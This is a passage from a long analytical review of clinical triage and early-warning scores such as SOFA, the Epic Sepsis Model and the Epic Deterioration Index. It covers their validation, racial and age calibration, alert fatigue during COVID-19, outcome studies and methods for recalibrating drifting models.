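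- Staff recalculate the score 48 and 120 hours after ventilation starts, and every 48 hours after that. A patient who does not improve enough can lose the ventilator.

The patient's own doctor supplies the data but does not make the decision. If several adults have an equal claim, the hospital holds a lottery. The triage officer may not otherwise compare patients, because the task force thought such comparisons would introduce bias against disadvantaged groups.

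A patient with a SOFA score of 8 can get a ventilator if no red patient is waiting. At 48 hours she can move up to red if her score is below 11 and she is clearly improving. At 120 hours she needs a score below 7 and further improvement. If her score stays at 8, she may lose the ventilator to a new arrival. Han and Koch print the first red limit as "below 7", which leaves a patient with exactly 7 points without a colour, while Miller and colleagues take it as 7 or lower.

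### Why planners chose SOFA

In 2006, an expert panel in Ontario drafted a rationing rule based on SOFA. New York adapted the rule, and the British Department of Health recommended it for an influenza pandemic. Adeniji and Cusack (2011), in *The Simple Triage Scoring System (STSS) successfully predicts mortality*, explain that planners wanted an objective, reproducible measure based on physiology. SOFA was simple, and intensive care patients with higher scores had been more likely to die. But its designers had meant it to describe organ failure in patients with sepsis, and the Ontario panel could not know which virus would cause the pandemic or how it would make people ill.

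The panel excluded patients with a SOFA above 11 because it expected more than 90% of them to die. That figure matches the results of a Belgian study of 352 intensive care patients, in which 20 of the 21 patients with such scores died. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for their death rate is wide, from about 76% to nearly 100%.

### Tests around the 2009 influenza pandemic

*Sequential Organ Failure Assessment in H1N1 pandemic planning* (2011) checked this threshold against 10,204 patients admitted to three intensive care units between 2003 and 2008, and against the H1N1 influenza patients who arrived in 2009. Miller and colleagues' later data from American hospitals allow the same check.

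| Patients with a SOFA above 11 | Died |
|---|---|
| Belgian study | 95% (20 of 21) |
| Three units, 2003–08 | 59% |
| The same units, H1N1 patients, 2009 | 31% |
| American hospitals, 2014–15 | 50% |

In the three units, mortality passed 90% only at scores above 20, which 0.2% of patients had. Mortality also depended on the illness. Among patients who scored above 11, 29% of those with poisoning died, compared with 67% of those with neurological conditions. The H1N1 figure has a confidence interval of 5% to 56%, which implies a sample of only about 13 patients, but even the upper limit is far below 90%. A rule that refused these patients intensive care would have turned away many who survived.

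Adeniji and Cusack applied Ontario's exclusion criteria to 62 adults with H1N1 at a Southampton hospital. The criteria would have excluded five patients, one for a SOFA score above 11 and four for cancer or cystic fibrosis, and all five survived. The three patients who died had all arrived with a SOFA score of 7 or less, which would have put them in New York's top tier. The researchers preferred the Simple Triage Scoring System, which uses age, mental state and vital signs and needs no blood tests. Its AUROC for predicting admission to intensive care was 0.88, against 0.77 for SOFA, but three deaths were too few to show which score better predicts survival.

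Christian, Hamielec and colleagues (2009), in *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool*, applied the full Ontario triage process to 234 patients from two Canadian intensive care units during eight busy weeks without a pandemic. Four intensive care doctors, three of whom had helped draft the rule, acted as triage officers. Two officers independently scored each patient, seeing one day's data at a time without knowing the outcome. The colours assigned on admission separated patients well by survival, which was 94% in red, 63% in yellow and 25% in blue.

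The later reassessments worked less well. Of the patients rated blue at 48 hours, 45% survived, as did 5 of the 7 (71%) rated blue at 120 hours. In all, 93 patients were blue or met an exclusion criterion at some point, and 30 of them survived, including 13 who had become blue because their SOFA had not fallen enough. The rule would have freed 895 of 1,701 intensive care days. If all 30 survivors had died for lack of a bed, staff would have needed to save more than one extra patient for every 30 days freed for the rule to save lives overall. That seems achievable in a severe shortage, but the study had no queue of waiting patients to test it on.

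The officers also disagreed so often that a third doctor had to settle 55% of cases, compared with a target of under 5%, mostly because one officer judged differently from the rest. At one hospital, the officers' agreement at 120 hours was no better than chance. Decisions about a patient under the rule could therefore depend on who was on duty, even though planners had chosen SOFA to prevent that.

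A rule can also free beds by excluding patients who are not very ill. In *A multicentre evaluation of two intensive care unit triage protocols* (2012), Cheung, Myburgh and colleagues had doctors apply the Ontario rule and one from New South Wales to 805 patients in eight Australian intensive care units. By 120 hours, the Ontario rule would have freed 65% of the bed-days these patients used, compared with at most 37.5% under the New South Wales rule. Much of the gain came from patients at low risk of death, because the Ontario rule admits only those who need a ventilator or support for their blood pressure. Only 12% of the patients died in intensive care. The study does not show how the low-risk patients would have fared on an ordinary ward.

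COVID-19 also raised doubts about when to reassess patients, since many were ventilated for weeks. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* tested a French rule that considers a patient's earlier health first and SOFA second, and reassesses after 7 to 10 days, when the course of COVID-19 typically changes. Reassessment at day 10 consistently predicted later outcomes. New York's 120-hour deadline falls before this period. *How common SOFA and ventilator time trial criteria would have performed*, a simulated test in COVID-19 patients, describes the New York strategy as unvalidated.

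### Race and the kidney score

Miller and colleagues used 111,885 intensive care encounters at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015 to examine whether a given SOFA score carries the same risk for Black and White patients. These were not surge patients, and only 14% had a respiratory illness as their main diagnosis. The table sorts the encounters by New York's triage tiers.

| SOFA | Share of White patients | Share of Black patients | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
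|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 83.0% | 82.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| 8–11 | 13.1% | 13.5% | 21.1% | 22.2% |
| 12 or more | 3.9% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

The tiers contain almost equal shares of each group, so a study that only counted patients per tier would miss the difference in calibration. In the top tier, Black patients' odds of death were 0.70 times those of White patients in the same hospital (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.78), so SOFA overstated Black patients' risk relative to White patients'.

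The kidney component accounts for part of this. SOFA scores kidney function mainly by blood creatinine. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with equal kidney function, and in these data 20% of them had chronic kidney disease, compared with 12% of White patients. SOFA gives the same points for a long-standing high creatinine as for a sudden rise. The hypothetical ventilated patient with a total of 8 got 2 of her points for a creatinine of 2.1. If that were her usual level, it would be little evidence of how ill she is now. Without those points, she would score 6 and be in New York's top tier. At equal kidney scores, Black patients' odds of death were 0.91 times those of White patients. The blood clotting component was slightly off in the other direction, with odds 1.09 times as high at equal scores.

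The Black patients were also younger, with an average age of 57 against 64.5, but some of the difference remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis. It also remained when they left out patients on dialysis or with limits on their treatment, and when they looked only at respiratory patients.

To measure the effect on rationing, the researchers raised the SOFA thresholds for Black patients by 2 points, the amount needed for the odds of death among those eligible for treatment to match those of White patients. In a severe shortage, when only the top tier gets treatment, this change would have made another 1,501 of Black patients' encounters (9%) eligible under New York's tiers and another 2,601 under Pennsylvania's stricter ones. These counts may overstate the number of wrong decisions, because the method adds sicker patients until the group averages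 match, and an added patient did not necessarily have a lower risk than the White patients already eligible. In New York's middle tier, from which the extra patients would come, Black patients died about as often as White patients.

Two studies of COVID-19 patients in the Yale New Haven health system are not independent, because they cover nearly the same months of 2020 and many of the same people. Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021), in *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, found that 20% of Black patients reached a SOFA of 6 or more within a day of admission, compared with 14% of White and 11% of Hispanic patients. After adjustment for age, chronic illness and other factors, Black patients' odds of such a score were 1.49 times those of White patients (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.99). Yale's rationing protocol, which the hospitals approved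 but never activated, would have relied on these scores.

In Roy, Showstark and colleagues (2021), *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Black patients at Yale had higher SOFA scores than White patients but did not die more often. In hospital, 11.0% of Black patients died, compared with 14.6% of White patients. Roy and colleagues conclude that rationing by SOFA would have denied care to Black patients who were doing as well as White ones. But the White patients were much older, with a median age of 75 against 62. After adjustment for age, SOFA and other factors, the odds of death were about equal (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.54). Most of the mismatch between scores and deaths therefore probably arose because SOFA omits age. Only about a quarter of these patients entered intensive care, so the result is less direct evidence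 about rationing than Miller and colleagues' study.

### Adding age to SOFA

In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025), Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues tested how much age would improve the predictions. They used records from 22 hospitals in the American Midwest between March 2020 and March 2022. Every patient had received life support (drugs for shock, a ventilator, or oxygen treatment for severe respiratory failure). To imitate an intensive care unit in a severe surge, the researchers sampled admissions so that 90% were COVID-19 positive, which left 7,660 patients.

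The study predicts the outcome of each episode of life support. An episode ended once the patient had been off support for more than eight hours, and it counted as a death if the patient died in intensive care or moved to hospice care. Many patients appear more than once among the 16,711 episodes. In the St Louis hospitals, 14% of episodes ended in death, but about 38% of patients were counted as deaths. Results were similar when the researchers counted only first episodes.

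They fitted three models at 12 hospitals in the Chicago area and tested them at 10 hospitals around St Louis.

| Model | AUROC, Chicago | AUROC, St Louis |
|---|---|---|
| New York's three tiers | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| SOFA | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Age plus SOFA | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.66 for age plus SOFA in St Louis, but its results section gives 0.62 for St Louis and 0.66 for Chicago. The abstract probably repeats the Chicago figure by mistake. Adding age to SOFA improves the ranking with either figure, though 0.62 is still weak.

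New York's tiers did little better than chance in St Louis, partly because they are coarse. SOFA was 7 or lower in 77% of episodes there, so two episodes chosen at random would fall in the same tier about 64% of the time. A triage team using the rule would therefore often have to choose between patients by lottery.

Calibration by age was much worse than the overall figures suggest. In St Louis, SOFA alone predicted 13% mortality for patients under 40 and 14% for those over 80, but the observed rates were 5% and 31%. The older patients had lower SOFA scores on average (5.3 against 6.25), so the rule would have tended to favour them. Age plus SOFA came closer to the observed rate in nearly every age group. The researchers had adjusted both models to the overall death rate in St Louis, so the study does not test whether either model would correctly predict the overall death rate in a new hospital.

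Their combined score is:

0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

The new score counts each decade of age as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA of 9 gets 0.26 × 12 + 9 = 12.1, while a 75-year-old with a SOFA of 6 gets 0.26 × 57 + 6 = 20.8. New York's rule ranks the older patient (red) ahead of the younger one (yellow), and the new score reverses that order. Based on its published weights, the older patient's odds of death are nearly three times as high as the younger one's. Anyone older than about 41 with a SOFA of 6 would rank behind the 30-year-old.

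The weight of 0.26 may not suit other hospitals or diseases. It is the effect of one year of age divided by the effect of one SOFA point, so age should count for less in a hospital where SOFA is a better predictor. The relation between age and death also depends on the epidemic. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, whereas severe illness in the 2009 influenza pandemic was most common in the young. Hermsen and colleagues say their score needs testing in other kinds of crisis.

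Age also corrected only part of the racial difference.

| Patients | Died | SOFA predicted | Age plus SOFA predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Chicago | 25.9% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| Black, Chicago | 20.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| White, St Louis | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Black, St Louis | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |

Adding age reduced the overestimate among Black patients from 3.1 percentage points to 2.2 in Chicago but barely changed it in St Louis. The researchers reject adding race to the score because that would openly rank patients by race. They suggest changing the parts of SOFA that cause the error, such as the kidney component.

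### Survival with and without life support

None of the 22 hospitals ran out of ventilators or activated crisis standards, so the death rates come from patients who received treatment. These rates do not show how much treatment improved each patient's chances, which a triage team would also need to know. Ranking by predicted survival is correct if everyone would die without a ventilator, because the patient most likely to survive with one then also gains the most from it. Death without a ventilator is a reasonable assumption for a patient in complete respiratory failure, but less so for some of the patients in Hermsen and colleagues' study who needed only oxygen through a mask, because a few of them might have survived on an ordinary ward.

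Recorded deaths also reflect decisions about treatment. Families and doctors may stop life support sooner for an 85-year-old than for a 35-year-old in the same condition, and the study counted a move to hospice as a death. Some of the apparent effect of age could therefore come from these decisions. In a real shortage, overcrowding could also change the ranking if it harmed some kinds of patients more than others.

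### The dispute over age

Planners have disagreed about age since before COVID-19. Ontario's draft excluded everyone over 85. In Christian and colleagues' pilot study, 3 of the 13 patients who met that criterion survived. New York's task force decided not to use advanced age as a criterion. It also defined survival as getting through the present illness, because it thought predictions of long-term survival could be influenced by personal bias and opinions about quality of life.

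Hermsen and colleagues argue that leaving age out is itself unfair. If SOFA overstates the risk for young adults, a rule based on it denies them treatment they are likely to benefit from. It may also disadvantage Black patients, who tend to become critically ill at a younger age. Governments already used age to decide who got COVID-19 vaccines and antiviral drugs first.

Opponents worry that age will serve as a proxy for the value of a person's remaining years. Tolchin and colleagues report that American planners widely rejected the goal of saving the most years of life because it would probably discriminate against older people, people with disabilities and marginalised racial groups, who have shorter life expectancies. The combined score avoids that objection because it predicts only whether a patient will survive intensive care. But it still gives a healthy 75-year-old almost 15 points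 for age, the same as a frail one, and an AUROC of 0.62 is weak support for such a large penalty.

Disability raises a similar problem even when age is not considered. A person with chronic kidney disease starts with extra SOFA points. New York's rule exempts people who live on ventilators in long-term care, but treats them like everyone else once they enter an acute hospital. Han and Koch acknowledge that this may deter these patients from seeking hospital care. Other rules consider chronic illness explicitly. *Model hospital policy for allocation of ventilators* excludes nobody in advance, but combines SOFA scores and life-shortening conditions into a priority score from 1 to 8. Miller and colleagues found that adding chronic illness to Pennsylvania's tiers lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of White patients.

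The law is also unsettled. In 2020 the Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, issued guidance against denying care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life or judgements of a person's worth based on disability or age. Many states then removed age from their crisis standards or gave it less weight. Hermsen and colleagues point out that the guidance was not binding and that no court had tested it. They also quote the office as allowing a programme to use age as a proxy for a characteristic that it must measure but cannot practically measure directly in each person. They argue that short-term survival is such a characteristic, because nobody can observe it in advance. A critic could reply that doctors can directly examine a patient's heart, other organs and general health, and that with a better clinical score, age might add less to the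 prediction.

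## Records and before-and-after studies of scores in use

Hospitals rarely activated their rationing rules, but many used ward scores every day of the pandemic, and their software logged the alerts. These logs show how much work a score created and when. To find out whether the alerts helped patients, researchers have to compare patients treated with and without them, often by comparing the months before a hospital introduced the alerts with the months after.

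### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals together.

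| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Cancelled operations explain part of the higher alert rate, because patients in hospital for planned surgery are less likely to trigger an alert. But even if none of the 3,525 patients no longer in hospital would have triggered one, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, a rate of 14.4% rather than the observed 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients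 who were sicker than the earlier ones, or whose readings looked more like sepsis.

The weekly figures separate these two causes fairly well. In the two weeks after the week of the first case, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 2,969, while daily alerts rose by only 121. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by just 325, but daily alerts rose by 462.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and the alert counts alone cannot show whether the extra alerts were correct. Suppose 10% of the 953 earlier daily alerts, or about 95, were correct. The PPV would have fallen to 7% if all 410 extra daily alerts were false, but risen to 22% if half were correct.

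A correct alert could also have prompted the wrong response. A patient whose organs were failing because of the virus might count as a true case of sepsis. But Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not work against viruses.

A hospital could estimate the PPV by asking clinicians to review random samples of alerts from before and after the rise. They would need to review about 350 alerts from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 6%. The average hospital in the study had 40 alerts a day before the first case and 57 three weeks after it, so it would generate 350 alerts in six to nine days, but it would be harder to find clinicians with time to review 700 records during a surge.

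The averages also hide large differences between hospitals. The alert rate generally rose at larger hospitals, while smaller ones varied more.

### Michigan's pause

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee for such tools, recalls in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses found the alerts "untenable". Across the 24 hospitals studied, alerts had risen fastest between the second and third weeks, so a committee that met monthly might have acted too late.

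Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call Michigan's alerts spurious and blame dataset shift in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which Singh co-wrote. They argue that a fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection could now come from the virus, so the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. This is plausible, but the letter gives no accuracy figures to support it. Wong and colleagues, in a paper published four months later that Singh also co-wrote, present dataset shift only as a possible cause. They add that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short.

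Neither publication reports how patients fared during the pause. The hospital's earlier test of the model allows a rough estimate of how many useful warnings staff could have missed. In eleven months, the model flagged about 6,900 stays and identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. At that rate, a month without alerts would mean about 17 fewer useful warnings. Staff had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each useful warning, which would take nine and a half hours if each response took 15 minutes.

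Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the nurses would do with the time. In an ordinary month, it may be reasonable to spend nine and a half hours to treat one case of sepsis earlier. In April 2020, the same hours might have gone to patients on oxygen who needed constant watching. But busy staff may overlook more cases of sepsis than usual, so the hospital could have missed out on more than 17 useful warnings in each month of the pause.

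A hospital could pause alerts only on COVID-19 wards, where fever is the weakest sign of bacterial infection. It could also switch to a silent trial, in which the score keeps running but staff don't see the alerts, and use the results to decide when to turn the alerts back on.

Hospitals can also raise the alert threshold. Singh explains that the sepsis model's score, from 0 to 100, represents the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours, so a threshold of 6 means that staff respond to a stated risk of 6%. By the formula C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of a needed response and C is the harm of an unneeded one, that threshold is right if B is about 16 times C. If a staff shortage doubles C, the threshold should rise to about 11. The model was poorly calibrated at Michigan, so a score of 6 there did not reliably mean a 6% risk. The hospital would have had to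 choose a new threshold by counting the alerts it would remove and the true cases it would miss.

### How staff can recognise a shift

Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to notice when a model's predictions disagree with their own judgement, and to ask whether anything in their practice has recently changed. Their checklist covers changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. Their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* gives examples of each, several of which could easily occur in a surge.

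One model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital replaced its record-keeping software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. A hospital that opens extra intensive care beds with borrowed monitors or temporary record forms could have the same problem.

Order sets, which are bundles of tests that doctors can request together, can also distort risk scores. In one study of laboratory data, when doctors ordered a test was more informative to a model than the result for up to 86% of tests. A model that treats the order as a warning sign will overestimate risk once the test is part of a routine bundle. A nurse who knows the hospital introduced a COVID-19 admission bundle on Monday can report this on Tuesday, long before there are enough outcomes to measure calibration.

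The supplement also describes Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels in the United States. It relied too heavily on the usual seasonal pattern and missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which came outside the normal season.

A clinician who sees only her own patients is unlikely to notice a change in a model's calibration. Suppose she treats 20 patients whom the model gives a 10% risk of deterioration. She should expect two to deteriorate if the model is right, and four if the true risk has doubled. But four or more will deteriorate about 13% of the time even if the model is right, and three or fewer will deteriorate about 41% of the time if the risk has doubled.

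Finlayson and colleagues therefore want clinicians to report concerns to a committee that can combine reports and check the model's performance. The committee should make reporting easy and tell whoever reports a problem what it did in response. They offer this as expert advice in a letter and don't test whether hospitals that follow it detect problems sooner.

Staff reports are also more likely to reveal false alarms than missed cases. Michigan's nurses noticed excessive alerts because each one interrupted their work. If a score had instead stopped flagging younger patients who were about to deteriorate, nurses would have had no interruptions to complain about. To find missed cases, a hospital has to check afterward whether the score had flagged the patients who died or went to intensive care.

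### Safeguards at the bedside

Suppose the software issues a sepsis alert for a patient who has COVID-19 and a fever. A hospital that doesn't want staff to follow the score automatically could use these procedures:

- The nurse examines the patient, repeats the vital signs and checks whether the readings behind the alert are still current.
- A nurse or doctor who disagrees with the alert overrides it and records a reason, such as "fever from known COVID-19, no sign of bacterial infection".
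- If they are unsure, a second clinician assesses the patient, ideally before seeing the score.
- If the patient is getting worse, staff call the rapid-response team, a group with critical care skills that treats patients on ordinary wards.
- A committee counts the alerts and the reasons for overrides, and changes the threshold if the same reason keeps appearing.
- A named person, whom staff can reach at any hour, has the authority to switch the alerts off and must tell every ward when this happens.

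Staff also need to be able to call for help when a low-scoring patient worries them. The evidence for these procedures is uneven, and much of it comes from outside epidemic surges.

Staff have less time to reassess patients during a surge. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that a triage nurse has three to five minutes for each patient, and that pressure and fatigue make nurses less efficient. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, which drew on observations and interviews with staff in three Danish emergency departments, found that staff negotiated and revised triage decisions as circumstances changed, rather than making a single, standardised decision. If a crowded department doesn't have time for these revisions, the first assessment matters more, whether a nurse or a model made it.

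Overrides depend on staff being willing to disagree with the software. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues illustrates automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies suggested that radiologists performed better with the software, but some later analyses found that they performed worse. Nurses on a crowded ward work under different conditions, so the size of the effect may differ for them. The danger on a ward is that staff take the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe, which is a good reason for a second clinician to examine the patient before looking at the score.

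Alert fatigue causes the opposite error, because staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore the correct ones. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that when Duke's hospital automated alerts from the National Early Warning Score, unexpected intensive care transfers and deaths did not fall, and ward nurses developed considerable alarm fatigue. The institute was proposing a replacement model, so it had some reason to emphasise the old system's failings. Nurses' complaints at Michigan also suggest fatigue, but Singh says the 24-hospital study did not measure it.

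Both errors can occur on the same ward. A nurse may dismiss the tenth sepsis alert of her shift, yet feel reassured when another patient has none. Fewer alerts would help with the first error but could make the second worse, because more of the sick patients would have no alert.

### Second opinions

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* describes a two-month comparison of how well triage nurses and a model trained on more than a million past visits predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit. Epocrates reports that nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted and the model 70.8%. The nurses' predictions were right for 81.6% of all patients and the model's for 85.4%.

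If the nurses and the model had missed patients independently of each other, only about 10% of admissions would have been missed by both. Yet combining their predictions did no better than using the model alone. The nurses and the model may have missed mostly the same patients, or the nurses' extra correct predictions may have come with too many incorrect ones.

The result could be different in the first weeks of an epidemic. A nurse may have heard that morning about a new disease with unusual signs, while the model is based only on past patients. The comparison also concerned admission rather than how urgently a patient needed treatment, and admission depends partly on hospital policy and available beds. Its figures are averages over two months, so they don't show how accurate the nurses or the model were on the most crowded shifts.

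Two human reviewers may also disagree too often for a second-opinion requirement to be practical. In the Canadian pilot of Ontario's rationing rule, a third doctor had to settle 55% of cases. A surge hospital that required a second opinion on every alert would need to plan for disagreements as well as reviews.

### Deaths before and after an alert system

Among the safeguards, rapid-response teams have the most evidence on patient outcomes, although it is not clear how much their timing matters. *Association of Time to Rapid Response Team Activation With Patient Outcomes* (2022), a study at three Pennsylvania hospitals, was prompted by uncertainty about whether calling the team early in a patient's decline improves outcomes.

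RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital system in New Jersey, announced the results of a study in *NEJM AI* by Thomas Nahass and colleagues, who examined 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index and automatically notified the rapid-response team when a patient reached the highest risk category.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients who died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
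| High-risk stays with a rapid-response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjustment for differences in patients' risk. The later patients were therefore somewhat less ill by the measures available, but this explains only part of the improvement.

The extra visits alone probably don't explain the rest. There were about 12 more stays with a rapid-response call per 100 high-risk stays, and an 18% reduction in the odds of death would prevent about 3.3 deaths per 100. That is about one death prevented for every four additional stays with a call, and few hospital interventions work that well. Earlier visits may also have helped some patients the team would have seen anyway. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic calls.

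The hospitals introduced other measures alongside the deterioration index. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a short 2024 report from an association of nursing leaders, also describes a sepsis alert and a programme for reviewing deaths. Any of these could have lowered mortality. The 20% fall covers two years, starting in mid-2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the hospital system formed the committee to validate the index only in February 2023, so deaths may have started to fall before the index's alerts began.

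The hospital system's announcement also doesn't give the dates of the two periods, so the earlier one may have included a COVID-19 wave. If it did, deaths could have fallen afterwards without any help from the alerts. For example, suppose that 18.6% of high-risk patients died in normal months and 40% died during a wave. If about a fifth of the earlier patients had come during the wave, the average for that period would be 23.1%, which matches the study's figure. Risk adjustment would remove some of this difference, but it could not fully account for overcrowding or for treatments that improved between the periods.

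A change in who counts as high-risk could have a similar effect. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the team at the first hospital adjusted the system because it was too sensitive, then defined red alerts as scores of 60 or more. If nurses later took vital signs more often, the software would record more brief scores at or above 60, and more patients with mild or passing problems would join the high-risk group. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died in the earlier period. If the same number died in the later period but the group had grown to 1,242, mortality would fall from 23.1% to 18.6% even though the alerts had saved nobody. This is an extreme case, and risk adjustment should correct for at least part of the effect. Comparing the number of high-risk patients per 1,000 admissions in the two periods would show whether the group had grown.

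Hospital deaths can also fall because patients die elsewhere. For example, a rapid-response visit may lead a family and doctors to discuss what care a dying patient wants, and the patient may then move to a hospice. Counting deaths within 30 days, wherever they happen, would avoid this problem.

### Comparing patients treated in the same months

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by comparing patients who were in hospital at the same time. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used regression discontinuity, which compares patients whose scores fall just above an alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly the same, but only the first triggers an alert, so the alert is the likely cause of any abrupt change in outcomes at the threshold. The researchers found no abrupt change there in the patient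 characteristics they measured, which supports the comparison.

HealthITAnalytics' *Clinical deterioration AI contributes to reduced care escalation risk* describes a study of 9,938 patients in four internal medicine units at one academic hospital between January 2021 and November 2022. Alerts based on the Epic Deterioration Index were associated with a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in the risk of escalation, which meant a rapid-response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The Delta and Omicron waves occurred during the study, but each would have affected patients both above and below the alert threshold.

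The result applies to patients close to the threshold and may not hold for those with much higher scores. The outcome also includes staff decisions. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside, the doctor may treat the patient without calling the rapid-response team, and this would count as a success in the study even if the patient was just as ill. In the RWJBarnabas hospitals, the alerts were supposed to produce more rapid-response calls, and they did. Whether fewer calls indicate success therefore depends on whom the alert notifies.

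A randomised trial summarised in NEJM Journal Watch provides stronger evidence. It assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems either to use an early warning system, which applied machine learning to nurses' entries in patients' records, or to continue without it. Among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. A wave of infection would reach units in both groups, so it could not explain this difference as it could in a before-and-after study.

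The trial tested a different system from the Epic Deterioration Index, so it doesn't confirm the RWJBarnabas result. NEJM Journal Watch notes that early warning systems based on physiological measurements have had mixed results. Systems that use nurses' notes may also be less reliable in a surge, because if nurses are too busy to write down their concerns, the software will have less information about the patients who worry them most.

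### Trials and evaluations of machine-learned triage

Evidence on patient outcomes is weaker for triage on arrival at the emergency department. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the introduction of an AI triage system at several sites. Three of its seven authors, including the first two, list an affiliation with Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, a company that makes medical tests. Nahass and colleagues evaluated a programme run by their own employers. Insiders often have the best access to the data, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt either system would learn more from a test by people who did not build or run it.

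*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a far larger effect than any of the ward studies. Boğa randomly assigned 18,000 adults in equal numbers to an AI-supported triage system, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester system. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 0.39 times as high in the AI group as in the Manchester group (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). Complications occurred in 4.42% of the AI group and 10.25% of the Manchester group.

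Randomisation balances the patients between groups, but one group can still affect another. If patients in all three groups shared the same doctors and rooms, moving an AI-group patient forward in the queue would make someone in another group wait longer. Part of the difference between groups could then come from these longer waits, and that part would disappear if the whole department used the same system.

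The confidence interval also implies a surprisingly high number of deaths. If the odds ratio comes from a simple comparison of the two groups, an interval this narrow requires about 370 of the 6,000 Manchester patients, or 6%, to have died in the emergency department. Even among the Western Cape's suspected COVID-19 patients before Omicron, only 4.0% died or needed intensive care or breathing support within 30 days.

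## Experiments in detecting drift and updating models

A hospital whose score has lost accuracy can repair it in five ways, from choosing a new threshold to building a new model. Each repair generally needs more data than the one before, so it makes sense to start with the simplest one that could correct the fault.

The formulas use z, the log-odds that the logistic formula turns into a risk. If a model gives only a risk p, then z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Most of the repairs replace z with a new value, z′, which the software converts into a risk with the same logistic formula.

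| Repair | Formula | Data it needs | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Alert when risk is at least a new t | Recent scores, plus outcomes to count missed cases | Wrong probabilities, wrong ranking |
| Shift the intercept | z′ = a + z | Recent scores and the total number of outcomes | Predictions that are too extreme, wrong ranking |
| Correct intercept and slope | z′ = a + b × z | Each patient's score and outcome | Wrong ranking |
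| Refit | z′ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, with new weights | Each patient's readings and outcome | Risks that depend on something the model does not record |
| Rebuild | New inputs, often a new type of model | As for refitting, plus records of the new inputs | Kinds of patient missing from the new data |

A hospital can change a threshold within hours. If staff can review 40 patients a day and 60 pass the threshold, raising it to the 40th highest score on a typical recent day cuts the number to about 40. But this doesn't correct the errors in the predicted risks, which matters to anyone who reads them as probabilities.

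To shift the intercept, a statistician chooses the value of *a* that makes the predicted number of outcomes equal the observed number. On the invented ward, overcrowding doubled every patient's odds, so *a* is ln 2, or 0.69. This shift raises the three groups' predicted risks from 2%, 10% and 30% to about 4%, 18% and 46%, and the predicted number of deteriorations from 10 to 17.

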